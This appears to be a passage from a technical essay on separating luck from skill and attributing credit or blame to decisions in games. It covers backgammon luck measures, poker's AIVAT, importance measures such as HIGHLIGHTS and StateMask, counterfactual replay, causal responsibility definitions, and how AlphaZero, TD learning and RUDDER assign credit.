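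The formula models only one player, so it would count an opponent's moves as chance. In a two-player game, we can instead give the opponent a separate term. If V assumes best play by both sides, a move's advantage is the negative of its move loss, and the result is V₀ − L(A) + L(B) plus the effects of chance.

### One decision, several baselines

V depends on how we assume the player would choose, and this assumption is the baseline. Suppose a player can choose between a 0.7 and a 0.6 chance of winning. She chooses the 0.6 chance and wins.

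| Baseline | Starting value | Effect of her action | Effect of chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best play | 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.40 | 1 |
| Picking at random | 0.65 | −0.05 | +0.40 | 1 |
| Always taking the 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.40 | 1 |

All three sums are correct, but her choice scores −0.10, −0.05 or 0, depending on the baseline. If she had taken the 0.7, her action would have scored 0 against best play and +0.05 against picking at random. Best play is the natural baseline for finding errors. To judge whether she chose better than other players of her rating, we would use their typical choices instead. A reviewer who reports a move's effect has to state the baseline, because readers can't interpret the number without it.

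The effect of chance is the same in every row only because the game ends right after the chance event. Suppose instead that a coin toss either loses the game at once or leads to a position with two moves, one winning and one losing. The toss goes well, and the player picks the winning move. If the baseline is best play, her chance of winning starts at 0.50, rises by 0.50 with the toss and doesn't change with the move. If the baseline is picking moves at random, her chance starts at 0.25, rises by 0.25 with the toss and by 0.50 with the move. The baseline therefore changes how much of the result is attributed to luck as well as how much is attributed to her move.

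### How backgammon programs report luck

Backgammon programs usually take best play as the baseline and report errors and luck separately. *A Measure of Luck* (Zare, 2000) defines the luck of a roll as the position's value after the best move the roll allows, minus its value before the roll. In one of the paper's examples, converted to win probabilities, a player at 0.65 rolls well enough to reach 0.75 but plays badly and ends up at 0.70. Her luck is +0.10 and her error is 0.05.

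This measure doesn't always match how lucky a player feels. Suppose a player trails 10–0 in a match to 11 points, which gives her about a 3% chance of winning. She fights back to 10–10 and then loses, with no errors on either side. She has had 47 percentage points of good luck and 50 of bad luck, so her total is −3, the same as if she had lost 11–0.

Zare also points out that strong players are lucky more often than weak ones. For example, a player might start each match with a 0.50 chance of winning and gain a net 0.10 because she loses less through errors than her opponent does. Her luck must then be +0.40 if she wins and −0.60 if she loses. For her luck to average zero, she has to win 60% of her matches. She is therefore lucky in 60% of them, even though her rolls are no better on average than anyone else's.

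According to *Luck analysis* in the GNU Backgammon manual, the program rates a roll "very lucky" if it leaves the player more than 0.6 points better off than the average roll would. In a game where only winning or losing counts, 0.6 points equals 30 percentage points of winning chance. The program also adds up each player's luck and gives it a humorous rating, such as "Cheater" for the luckiest players.

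Error rates are harder to compare between programs. The program Snowie divides a player's total error by the number of moves both sides made, while GNU Backgammon divides it by the number of that player's unforced moves (Shaw, 2024, *Error rate and Luck adjusted result*). Shaw expects GNU Backgammon's rates to be about twice Snowie's. The *Overall rating* page of the GNU Backgammon manual gives a ratio of 1.4, based on about 300 matches. The ratio may be below two because GNU Backgammon's denominator also includes decisions about doubling the stakes.

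Averages can also obscure how much a player loses through her decisions. In another of Zare's examples, a player either makes an error of 0.015 that leaves her next three moves forced, or avoids it and then makes three errors of 0.01. In the first case, her total error is half as large, but her average error per unforced move is twice as large.

### Two ways to estimate skill

We can measure the difference in skill between two players by comparing their errors or by subtracting the luck from the result. The two methods would give the same answer if the values were perfect, but they can give very different answers when the values are an engine's estimates.

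A GNU Backgammon user asked about a match he had won. His errors had lost him 39.6 percentage points and his opponent's had lost 64.2, so by this measure he had outplayed his opponent by 24.6 points. But the program calculated his net luck as 39.8 points, and a win from an even start gains 50, which left only 10.2 for skill. Adding 24.6 for skill and 39.8 for luck to the starting value of 50 gives 114.4, when a win is worth 100.

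In his reply, Veldhuizen (2025) explains that the two methods would agree only if the engine's evaluations were perfect. The engine's mistakes can accumulate in the error count, while in the luck count they average out over many games. He adds that the program probably still uses its shallowest search for luck by default, so a deeper setting should reduce the difference.

The error count also favours whoever plays like the engine. In a second article, Zare (2000) notes that Snowie would rate its own play as perfect. Similarly, according to the GNU Backgammon manual, if the program uses its shallow setting to analyse a game between that setting and a deeper one, it rates the shallow setting as the favourite.

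To keep the luck count unbiased, Zare compares the value after a roll with the average value after all possible rolls, not with the engine's estimate before the roll. Suppose the engine rates a position at 0.60, but then rates half of the possible rolls at 1 and half at 0. Luck measured from 0.60 is +0.40 or −0.60, which averages −0.10. If it is measured from 0.50, the average of the ratings after the roll, it is +0.50 or −0.50, which averages zero. The average is zero even if those ratings are wrong.

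Zare tried this on a match that Jellyfish won against Snowie. By Snowie's own evaluations, Snowie played better by 0.8 percentage points. Zare put Jellyfish's luck at 43 points, which left it ahead by about 7 points in skill. (With two wrong signs corrected, the rolls he lists add up to about 35 points of luck, which would leave about 15 for skill.) Zare warns that for a single match, the unbiased luck-based figure is probably further from the truth than the biased error count. It becomes more useful over many matches, because its noise averages out while the bias in the error count does not.

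### AIVAT, step by step

Poker adds hidden cards and players who deliberately randomize their choices. Results vary so much that the program Claudico's loss to four professionals over 80,000 hands was only on the edge of statistical significance, even though the professionals would consider the margin huge.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, remove more of this luck than a correction for the cards alone can. Their method, the action-informed value assessment tool, estimates a player's average winnings in chips. It needs the strategy of at least one player, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, which the developers of a program can supply. It works as follows:

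1. Before the match, choose a rule that estimates how many chips the player will win after any card or action.
2. For each card dealt, take the average estimate over all cards that could have come, and subtract the estimate for the card that did come. This correction is negative after a lucky card.
3. Do the same for each action by a player whose strategy is known. The average now runs over the actions she could have chosen, weighted by their probabilities.
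4. Replace the final result with an average over the hands she could have held, giving more weight to hands with which she would have been more likely to play this way. Apply the same averaging to the corrections.
5. Add the corrections to this average result.

The opponent's actions get no correction if his strategy is unknown, as Schmid notes.

The corrections average zero even when the estimates are poor. Suppose a program bets 30% of the time and checks 70%. The first row below uses sensible estimates for betting and checking, and the second uses bad ones.

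| Estimates in chips | Correction after a bet | Correction after a check | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for a bet, 0 for a check | 3 − 10 = −7 | 3 − 0 = +3 | 0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 3 = 0 |
| −50 for a bet, 20 for a check | −1 + 50 = +49 | −1 − 20 = −21 | 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × (−21) = 0 |

Bad estimates can add noise instead of removing it, but they can't favour either player on average. A player also can't improve her expected score by changing her play to suit the estimates.

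AIVAT treats the program's own random choices as luck, while a backgammon report would score them as good or bad moves. In Pan and Schölkopf's terms, the baseline is the program's own strategy, so the effects of its actions average to zero and only the starting value reflects how well it plays. AIVAT therefore measures how good a strategy is but doesn't identify which decisions were mistakes.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of a weak program. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, which is how the last column was calculated.

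| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| Correct for cards only | 21.29 | 67% |
| Also average over the hands the player could have held | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The reduction was still tenfold when the weak program played a much stronger one. According to Schmid, eleven human professionals each completed 3,000 hands against the program DeepStack, and with AIVAT, DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

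### Estimates chosen after the match

The estimates can be poor, but the analyst has to finalize them before seeing the hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows what can happen when they are chosen afterward. Kim and Sandholm used 10,000 published hands between the program Pluribus and 13 professionals, and corrected only for the luck of the cards because they didn't have Pluribus's strategy.

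In their first experiment, they adjusted the estimates afterwards to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand (a big blind is one of the forced bets that start a hand). That is about twenty times what poker players consider an immense win rate, and the 14 players could not all have won, because they win their chips from each other.

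In the second experiment, they adjusted the estimates to push one player's result up or down. For every player, they could "prove" from the same hands both that he had won and that he had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶³. This works because someone who knows which cards came can give those cards low estimates, so that each correction makes the player look unlucky and raises his score.

These experiments were deliberately extreme, with a separate adjustable number for every situation in the data. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that broke the rule, and they say the original Pluribus analysis was correct. Still, that analysis shows how much a result can depend on the corrections. Pluribus lost 0.070 big blinds per hand in actual chips, but AIVAT estimated that its strategy won 0.048 per hand, with a standard error of 0.025.

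Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain. They report that this reduces the number of hands needed by 43%, but that is relative to their own unweighted method, which was noisier than counting chips. Compared with counting chips, the reduction is about 27%. The weighting can also introduce bias. With two other ways of fitting the estimates, the weighting changed Pluribus's result from a loss of 0.08 big blinds per hand to almost exactly zero.

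### Judge a decision by what the player knew

Someone reviewing a poker hand may see cards that the player couldn't. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent makes a final bet of 50. The player's hand beats only a bluff. She can fold and win nothing, or call, which wins 150 chips if he is bluffing and loses 50 if he isn't. From his earlier play, she estimates he is bluffing 40% of the time. Calling is worth 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 50 = 30 chips, so she calls, and he shows a better hand.

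The call was the best action given what she knew, though it looks like a 50-chip mistake with both hands face up. Against best play, she starts at +30, her action has an advantage of 0, and chance contributes −80, for a result of −50. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) extend their formula this way by defining V and Q from what the player has observed so far and counting anything she learns later as chance.

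The 40% is also an assumption, and a reviewer has to state it along with the baseline. If the opponent bluffed only 10% of the time, calling would lose 30 chips on average. Schmid explains that when information is hidden, a position's value depends on how likely each hidden hand is, which depends on how both players act earlier in the game.

Hidden information can also require a player to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that she always chooses rock can beat her every time, so her best strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. She will sometimes choose rock against paper and lose, but this doesn't make rock a mistake. Against an opponent who also mixes evenly, all three choices are worth 0.5, counting a draw as half a win.

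The same applies to the poker hand. If exactly a quarter of the opponent's bets are bluffs, calling and folding are both worth 0. But if the player always folds, the opponent can bluff more often, and if she always calls, he can bet only his strong hands. In this simplified game, she should call at random two times in three. His bluffs then win 100 chips one time in three and lose 50 two times in three, so he gains nothing by changing how often he bluffs. Some of her calls will lose to better hands and some of her folds will give the pot to a bluff, but neither is an error.

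Even a perfect solution may not give each hidden choice a single value. Suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors chooses evenly and keeps her choice hidden. Every reply is then equally good. If her opponent always plays rock, her paper is worth 1, and if her opponent always plays scissors, it is worth 0, but the value of the game is 0.5 in both cases. Schmid shows that this can happen in other games with hidden information, so a reviewer who scores a hand by the values in one solution may get a very different score from another solution.

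A reviewer can't tell from a single call whether a player calls too often. For a human player, the reviewer has to count the player's calls over many similar hands. For a program, the reviewer only needs to check the probability it gave each action, if the record includes those probabilities as well as the action it chose.

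## Find the decisions that mattered most

Move loss measures how much worse the played move was than the best move, not how much depended on the decision. A player who finds the only winning move has a loss of 0, and so does a player whose moves all lead to the same result. To tell these decisions apart, we have to look at the moves the players didn't choose.

The stone game below starts with ten stones. A moves first and B wins. The last column gives the value of the best move minus the value of the second best, from the perspective of the player to move.

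| Move | Stones left | Move loss | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B takes 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A takes 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B takes 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A takes 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B takes 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B's last two moves didn't worsen his position, but any other choice on either turn would have given A a winning position. A's last move didn't worsen hers either, because she was losing whatever she did. An important decision can still be easy, since even a beginner would take the last three stones.

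### Best move minus what?

We can define the importance of a decision as the value of the best move minus the second-best, average or worst value among the legal moves. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, and each is either good (worth 0.70) or bad (worth 0.10).

| Position | Minus second best | Minus average | Minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good move, 29 bad | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 2 good moves, 28 bad | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
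| 29 good moves, 1 bad | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Subtracting the second-best move's score from the best move's score is useful for judging whether a player had to find that exact move. It works well for choosing puzzles, but it gives 0 whenever two moves tie for best, even if every other move loses.

Subtracting the average measures how much a player would expect to lose by choosing carelessly. In a won position with no draws available, the result equals the share of moves that lose, which Anderson and colleagues call blunder potential. A plain average includes moves that nobody would consider, so for a human player we should weight each move by how often similar players choose it. If they find one of the two good moves 95% of the time, the importance of that position falls from 0.56 to 0.03. The weighted version therefore measures how hard it is to find a good move as well as what is at stake.

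Subtracting the value of the worst move shows how much could go wrong. This measure is reasonable when a player has few options and might take any of them. In chess, almost every position has a move that gives away the queen, so the measure makes almost every position look important.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a position's importance to Clouse (1996) and finds eight works that define a "critical state" in different ways. A list of a game's critical moments is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to choose them.

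### HIGHLIGHTS: show the positions with the most at stake

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the gap between the best and worst moves to make short videos of a program's play, so that people can judge the program without watching it for hours. The algorithm runs 50 games and calculates each position's importance from the program's own values. It keeps five clips of 40 positions each and replaces the least important clip when it finds a more important position.

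The test used three programs that played a version of Pac-Man, where the player has at most four moves to choose from at a time. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two programs at a time and chose one to play for them, with a bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people in one comparison, perhaps because the best program took more risks early in play.

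A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids showing similar scenes. It compares each new position with the most similar clip already chosen, rather than the least important one. This version helped people distinguish the two weaker programs, but made no significant difference in the other comparisons. People chose better with the original HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones, but were no more confident.

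These experiments show that the clips help people compare programs, but not that the chosen positions decided any particular game. Amir and Amir say their measure may make little sense when there are many possible moves, because a program would never consider the worst one. They also note that a weak program may not recognize which positions are important. For example, if a stone-game program wrongly gave all three moves from ten stones the same value, that position's importance would be 0.

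Two programs may also act alike in the important positions that HIGHLIGHTS selects, even if one is much better overall, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes. For example, every competent stone-game program takes the last three stones. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says the HIGHLIGHTS clips represent a program's best performance, and proposes further criteria to reveal the program's limitations.

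A reviewer could use this method on a single game by ranking its positions by a strong engine's values instead of the player's own. In chess or Go, the gap between the best move and the average or second-best move would be more informative than the gap between the best and worst moves.

### StateMask: replace moves and see whether the results change

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, measured importance without using a program's value estimates. They trained a second network, the mask, to choose in each position whether the program plays its own move or a different one picked at random. Training rewards the mask for replacing many moves while keeping the program's average result about the same. A position is important if the mask tends to keep the program's move there. In Pong, random moves do little harm while the ball is flying away from the program's paddle, but much more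 when it is about to arrive.

To test the mask, the researchers took 500 recorded games and found the stretch of each that the mask rated most important. They replayed each game up to that stretch, made the program move at random through it, and then let the program finish normally. If the stretch was important, the random moves should change the result a lot. They changed it more in the stretches StateMask chose than in those chosen by three other methods, in all ten games tested, including Connect 4 and Breakthrough. One of the other methods, LazyMDP, uses the gap between the best move and the average to judge importance.

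The test favours StateMask somewhat, because it replaces moves with random ones, just as the mask does in training. Its advantage also varies between games. When Cheng and colleagues attacked programs at 10% of their moves, using each method to choose where, the winning rates fell by these amounts:

| Game | StateMask | EDGE, an earlier method | LazyMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 points | 63.0 points | 36.2 points |
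| Connect 4 | 35.4 points | 33.3 points | 22.6 points |

In Connect 4, retraining the program from the positions that StateMask marked raised its win rate by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for EDGE, but this difference is smaller than the variation between StateMask's runs. The researchers also asked 41 people which method's choices best matched their intuition. For a strong program, 71% chose StateMask. The survey tested whether the choices look plausible, not whether they are correct.

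Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss decisions whose effects cancel out. Suppose a program always makes a mistake in one position and always finds the only winning move in another. Random moves would improve its results in the first and worsen them in the second. If the mask replaced both moves, its average result might stay the same, and both positions would look unimportant.

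### Replay a game with one decision changed

StateMask describes a program's play over many games. To find out whether a decision changed the result of one game, we can use counterfactual replay, which means changing the decision and playing on from there. In the stone game above, A made two errors: she took one stone from ten and one from seven. Suppose we correct only the error at ten, so she takes two and leaves eight. What happens next depends on the rule for the remaining moves:

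| Rule for the remaining moves | Result |
|---|---|
| Both players repeat their recorded moves | None, because B would have to take three stones when only two are left |
| Both players play perfectly | A wins |
| A takes one again on her next turn, and B plays his best moves | A loses |
| Both players choose at random | A wins 54% of the time |

In the third row, B takes two stones, A takes one and leaves five, and B takes one and leaves four. Under the last rule, the correction hardly matters, because A would win 51% of the time after her original move.

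We therefore can't answer the question "Would A have won if she had taken two?" until we state the rule. Perfect play shows what the better move was worth. To estimate what would probably have happened, we need to know how these players behave in other positions. We can run a program from the new position with its original settings, but we have to estimate a human player's behaviour from other games.

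Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, also argue that in any setting with several decision-makers, an action's effect depends on how the others respond to it. They measure the part of the effect that passes through the others' choices. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides that part among the individual decision-makers.

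If the players choose at random, we also need a rule for what they would have done in a different position. Suppose B rolls a die to decide how many stones to take. We can't tell from the probability of each move alone whether the same roll would have led to the same move with eight stones left as with nine. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that two models can give the same probabilities but different answers about what would have happened in a particular game.

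### Divide a loss between two errors

When a player makes several errors, we may want to divide the loss among them. One method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. We correct the errors one at a time, record how much each correction improves the result, and average each error's improvement over every possible order of correction.

For A's two errors, this requires the result with neither corrected, with either one corrected, and with both corrected. The table gives A's result under two replay rules:

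| Errors corrected | Perfect play follows a correction | Uncorrected errors recur |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Taking one from ten | 1 | 0 |
| Taking one from seven | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If perfect play follows a correction, either correction is enough to win. Whichever we make first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each error gets a share of 1/2. If uncorrected errors recur, only correcting the error at seven adds 1, whichever order we use, so that error gets a share of 1 and the error at ten gets 0.

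Measuring each move by how much it changes the value instead counts each of A's errors as a full lost game, because she gave up a winning position twice and B gave it back in between. The Shapley shares add up to 1 because they divide a single lost game.

The shares also depend on whose errors we include. If we add B's error to the list and assume perfect play after a correction, A's shares become 5/6 for taking one from ten and 1/3 for taking one from seven, and B's share is −1/6. B's share is negative because correcting his error can only hurt A. Correcting it also prevents A from reaching the position with seven stones, so correcting her error there no longer helps. A reviewer should therefore choose both the list of errors and the replay rule before calculating the shares.

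The method also becomes expensive in long games. With 20 errors there are over a million sets of corrections to replay.

### Which moves caused the result?

A simpler approach is to look for the causes of the loss without dividing it among the decisions. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If A would still have made her error at seven, taking one from ten fails this test because she would have lost anyway.

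The test can miss a cause when a backup plan would have produced the same result. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin poisons someone's water and would have done so at the next opportunity if the water had still been clean. The victim would have died either way, so the test doesn't count the poisoning by itself as a cause. An influential definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solves this by letting us hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. Here we hold fixed that the assassin didn't poison the water at the second opportunity, so without the first poisoning the victim survives.

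But holding actions fixed can give strange results when players respond to each other. Suppose B faces eight stones and takes two. A then takes two, leaving four, and B loses. If we hold A's reply fixed but have B take one, five stones remain and B can win. By the Halpern–Pearl definition, B's choice caused his loss, even though every move from eight loses to a good reply.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for such replies:

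1. Find a set of changed actions that would have altered the result, with every other action following the players' usual policies.
2. Check that no smaller part of the set would have been enough.
3. For each changed action, compare what the player knew in the replay with what she knew in the real game.
4. If her information is the same, the original action is part of the cause. If it is different, the changed action is only a condition for the alternative result.

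Under this definition, B's move from eight isn't a cause if A always answers correctly. In the poisoning example, the assassin's first action is the cause, while not poisoning the water later is a condition.

The researchers tested the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, in which players bid numbered cards for prizes. In one five-round game that ended in a draw, they found 19 combinations of causes and conditions, each describing a way one team could have won, so the team's failure to win could not be attributed to a single decision.

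The researchers also analysed 50 six-round games, with the two teammates making 12 decisions in each. In at least half of these games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more decisions as causes that the new definition would treat as conditions. This shows that the choice of definition matters in practice. It doesn't show that the new definition is right, because the researchers used their own criterion to identify the mistakes.

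### Use tree search to find causes

Checking every set of changes quickly becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a version of MCTS to search for causes in finished games. Along each path through the tree, the program picks a turn, a player and a different action, then either adds another change or stops. When it stops, it replays the game with those changes. If they alter the result, it records the set and skips larger sets that contain the same decisions.

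The search scores a set by how much responsibility the set assigns to each player and how close it brings the losing team to winning. The responsibility measure comes from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. A player's score for a set is the number of her actions in the cause divided by the total number of changes, including the conditions. Her degree of responsibility is her highest score over all the sets.

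When the team could have won only if two players had each changed one action, each player is responsible to degree 1/2. When either player alone could have won the game by changing one action, each is responsible to degree 1, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the search on Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, with two players on each team. For each version of each game, they took 50 games that the chosen team had failed to win, and considered up to four changes at a time. In versions with ten cards per player, the work needed to find the exact degrees of responsibility was:

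| Game | Tree search, at most | Checking every set, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | 420,000 steps | More than 10 billion steps |
| Spades | 350,000 steps | More than 6.2 billion steps |

These figures depend on knowing the players' policies and the random values behind each choice. When the researchers had to infer the random values from the recorded game, they averaged the degrees over ten possible sets of values. In more than 75% of the runs, the largest error was at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further search can't remove this uncertainty, because the record may not contain enough information to reconstruct those values. Developers who expect to investigate a program's games should therefore save its random seeds.

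The Chockler–Halpern measure also oddly lowers the assassin's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2 if he would have poisoned the water again, because the alternative result then requires two changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving a player's own conditions out of the total, so he can't reduce his responsibility by planning further wrongdoing.

### What could the player have known?

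A player can cause a loss without having had any way to know how to avoid it. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, distinguish two kinds of responsibility for the result of a particular game:

- A player is causally responsible if a different strategy would have changed the result, given the strategies the others actually used.
- She is strategically responsible if, at some point in the game, she could have guaranteed a different result with the information she had.

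In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock against paper is causally responsible for losing, because scissors would have won. But she isn't strategically responsible, because no choice guaranteed she wouldn't lose. In the stone game, A is responsible in both senses, because she could see how many stones were left and could have forced a win from ten or seven.

The definitions also apply to groups, and Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the members. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility for the death. Each of the ten has 1/10 of the strategic responsibility, because only all ten together could have made sure that the prisoner lived.

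Baier and colleagues apply the same reasoning when two people each do enough to cause an outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it just before Billy's would have. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, only Suzy is responsible, but Baier and colleagues hold both equally responsible. They argue that if two assassins shot someone at the same time, we would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first.

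The time their method takes to check whether a group is responsible grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree, but the trees of chess and Go are too large for this to be practical. The method also assigns responsibility to players rather than moves, so in a two-player game it can hold a player responsible for losing but can't divide the loss between her errors.

### Coaching, debugging and blame

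A coach can use move loss to find a player's errors. To find the correct decisions that deserve attention, the coach can compare the best move's value with a weighted average of the values of the moves similar players might choose. The coach doesn't need to divide the loss between A's errors, since A can learn from both. Telling A that taking one from ten had a share of 0 would wrongly suggest that the move was fine. However, both measures depend on an engine's values, and the weighted average also depends on a guess about what similar players would do. A large gap between the best move and the average may also come from a move that is obvious, or from one that no player of A's strength could find.

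A developer debugging a program wants to know whether fixing a decision would improve its results. The best test is to correct the decision and let the program play the rest of the game, first against the same opponent and then against others. But one fault can hide another. If A were a program, fixing only its move from ten would seem useless if it still went wrong on the next turn, so the developer should keep the fix and repeat the test after correcting the other fault. When there are thousands of games, StateMask can help the developer choose which positions to examine, though it may miss a fault when good decisions elsewhere make up for it.

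To assign blame, we should first ask whether the player could have guaranteed a better result with what she knew. Degrees of responsibility or Shapley shares can then help compare teammates, but calculating them may require the players' policies, which an investigator often has to guess. The replay rule can also shift all the blame from one decision to another, as it did with A's errors, so an investigator who chooses the rule after seeing the game can control which decision gets blamed. Baier and colleagues deliberately leave intentions and moral norms out of their account, so even an exact share wouldn't settle how much blame someone deserves.

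## How learning programs assign credit

A program that learns from its own games also has to divide credit for each result among the moves. It does this for millions of games, without anyone choosing a replay rule for each one. The numbers it uses are usually not a reliable explanation of why a particular game went the way it did, because a number can work very well in training and still be wrong about the game it came from.

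### Minsky's question and Samuel's early answer

In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem, in which a learner has to work out which of the many decisions behind a win deserve the credit. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect later versions of his question and find that they broadly agree. But some versions are about different things. One, "given an outcome, how relevant were past decisions?", concerns a game that is already over. Another, about "an action's influence on future rewards", concerns everything that might follow from a move.

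In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues define the credit assignment problem as learning, from finite experience, how much an action influences an outcome. Most methods use the action's value, Q, as a stand-in for its influence. Pignatelli and colleagues don't claim to settle what credit should be.

Two years before Minsky's paper, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had a partial answer to the credit-assignment problem. Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program took the score at the end of its expected line of play and stored it with the current position. Suppose the program always searched three moves ahead. If a later search ended at a stored position, that position's score was already based on a search three moves further, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could store the new score too and build on it in another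 game. Information about late positions therefore moved back to earlier ones without the program having to wait for the game's result.

This caused a problem when the program had two kings against one. Nearly every such position is a win, so nearly every move had a winning score, and nothing led the program to make progress. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly for every move the program passed it back, so that the program chose quick wins over slow ones and slow losses over quick ones. The adjusted scores were better for choosing moves but worse measures of who was winning, since a win in twenty moves is just as certain as a win in two.

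### What AlphaZero learns from a lost game

AlphaZero uses the final result more directly. Its training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running a tree search at every turn. It saves each position and the share of the search's visits that each move received.
2. When the game ends, it labels every position in the game with the result.
3. It trains the network on positions drawn at random from many recent games. The value output moves towards the label, and the priors move towards the visit shares.

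For each position, training tries to reduce

**4(z − V)² − Σ f · log P**

where z is the final result, V is the network's value, f is a move's share of the visits and P is its prior. (The factor of 4 converts DeepMind's scale of −1 to +1 into values from 0 to 1. The full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights.)

In the stone game from the section on scoring moves, A began with ten stones and lost because she took one stone instead of three when seven were left. From A's point of view, all six positions get the label 0. This is right for the last three, which she could no longer win against good play, but wrong for the first three, which were winning for her. Her opening move was the only correct one, but the position it led to gets the same label as the position after her mistake.

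The network can still learn good values from these labels because squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label. If A wins 70% of the games from a position, the best prediction is 0.70. The average over 100 games would typically be off by about 0.05, and over 10,000 games by about 0.005. Most chess and Go positions never recur exactly, so the network has to average over similar positions.

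In 2016, DeepMind's researchers found that when they trained AlphaGo's value network on every position from human games, it memorized the games' results instead of learning to evaluate positions. This happened because consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical and are labelled with the same result. The researchers solved the problem by taking only one position from each of 30 million games.

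The labels average out to the program's chance of winning as it currently plays, not its chance with perfect play. More games of the same kind cancel random errors, but they only confirm the wrong value where both sides share a blind spot, such as the one for rings of stones in Go.

AlphaZero learns which move it should have played from the search, not from the result. Suppose that with seven stones left, 760 of 800 visits went to taking three. The network then learns to give taking three a prior of 0.95, even though A took one and lost. She may have taken one only because of the random choice of moves in training games. The network can therefore learn the right move from a lost game, at the point where the player went wrong, without any step that finds the mistake or attributes the loss to it.

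### Pass the value back one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning doesn't label every position with the result. It moves the value of each position towards the value of the next one:

**V(s) ← V(s) + α · (V(s′) − V(s))**

Here s is a position, s′ is the next position, and α sets how far the value moves. After the last move, the actual result replaces V(s′). In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned to play at a very high level this way.

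The table shows A's values if the program trains on the same lost game three times. All values start at 0.5, and α is 0.5. The last column shows A's values if the program instead moves every value halfway towards the final result.

| Stones left | Value with perfect play | After game 1 | After game 2 | After game 3 | Final-result labels, after game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
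| 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The loss doesn't affect the value of the ten-stone position until the sixth game. This is slow, but it gives the program time to learn from other games that seven stones is a winning position. Once it has learned that, a later loss from seven stones no longer lowers the values of the positions before it.

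If the program has perfect values, the differences V(s′) − V(s) match the earlier review of this game, with −1 at A's mistake and 0 at every other move. But early in training, the only nonzero difference in the table is at B's last move, when he takes the three remaining stones. That is the right place for learning to start, but A had already lost the game by making the earlier mistake.

Even with perfect values, the learning rule lowers the value of seven stones from 1 to 0.5 because A lost from there. A reviewer wouldn't do this, because the position itself is as good for A as it was before. The change makes sense, though, for a program meant to estimate how often it will win with its own mistakes included.

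### RUDDER: reward the move that changed the prediction

Passing value back one step at a time works badly when a move's effect appears much later. Suppose a player picks up a key on move 3 and needs it to open a door on move 50. RUDDER, which Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a second network to predict the final result from the sequence of moves so far. It then gives each move the change in that prediction as its reward:

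**r(t) = g(t) − g(t − 1)**

Here g(t) is the prediction after move t, and g(0) is set to 0. The rewards add up to the last prediction, and a correction makes up any difference between that prediction and the actual result. If the predictions are good, picking up the key raises g at once, and the player gets the reward on move 3 instead of move 50.

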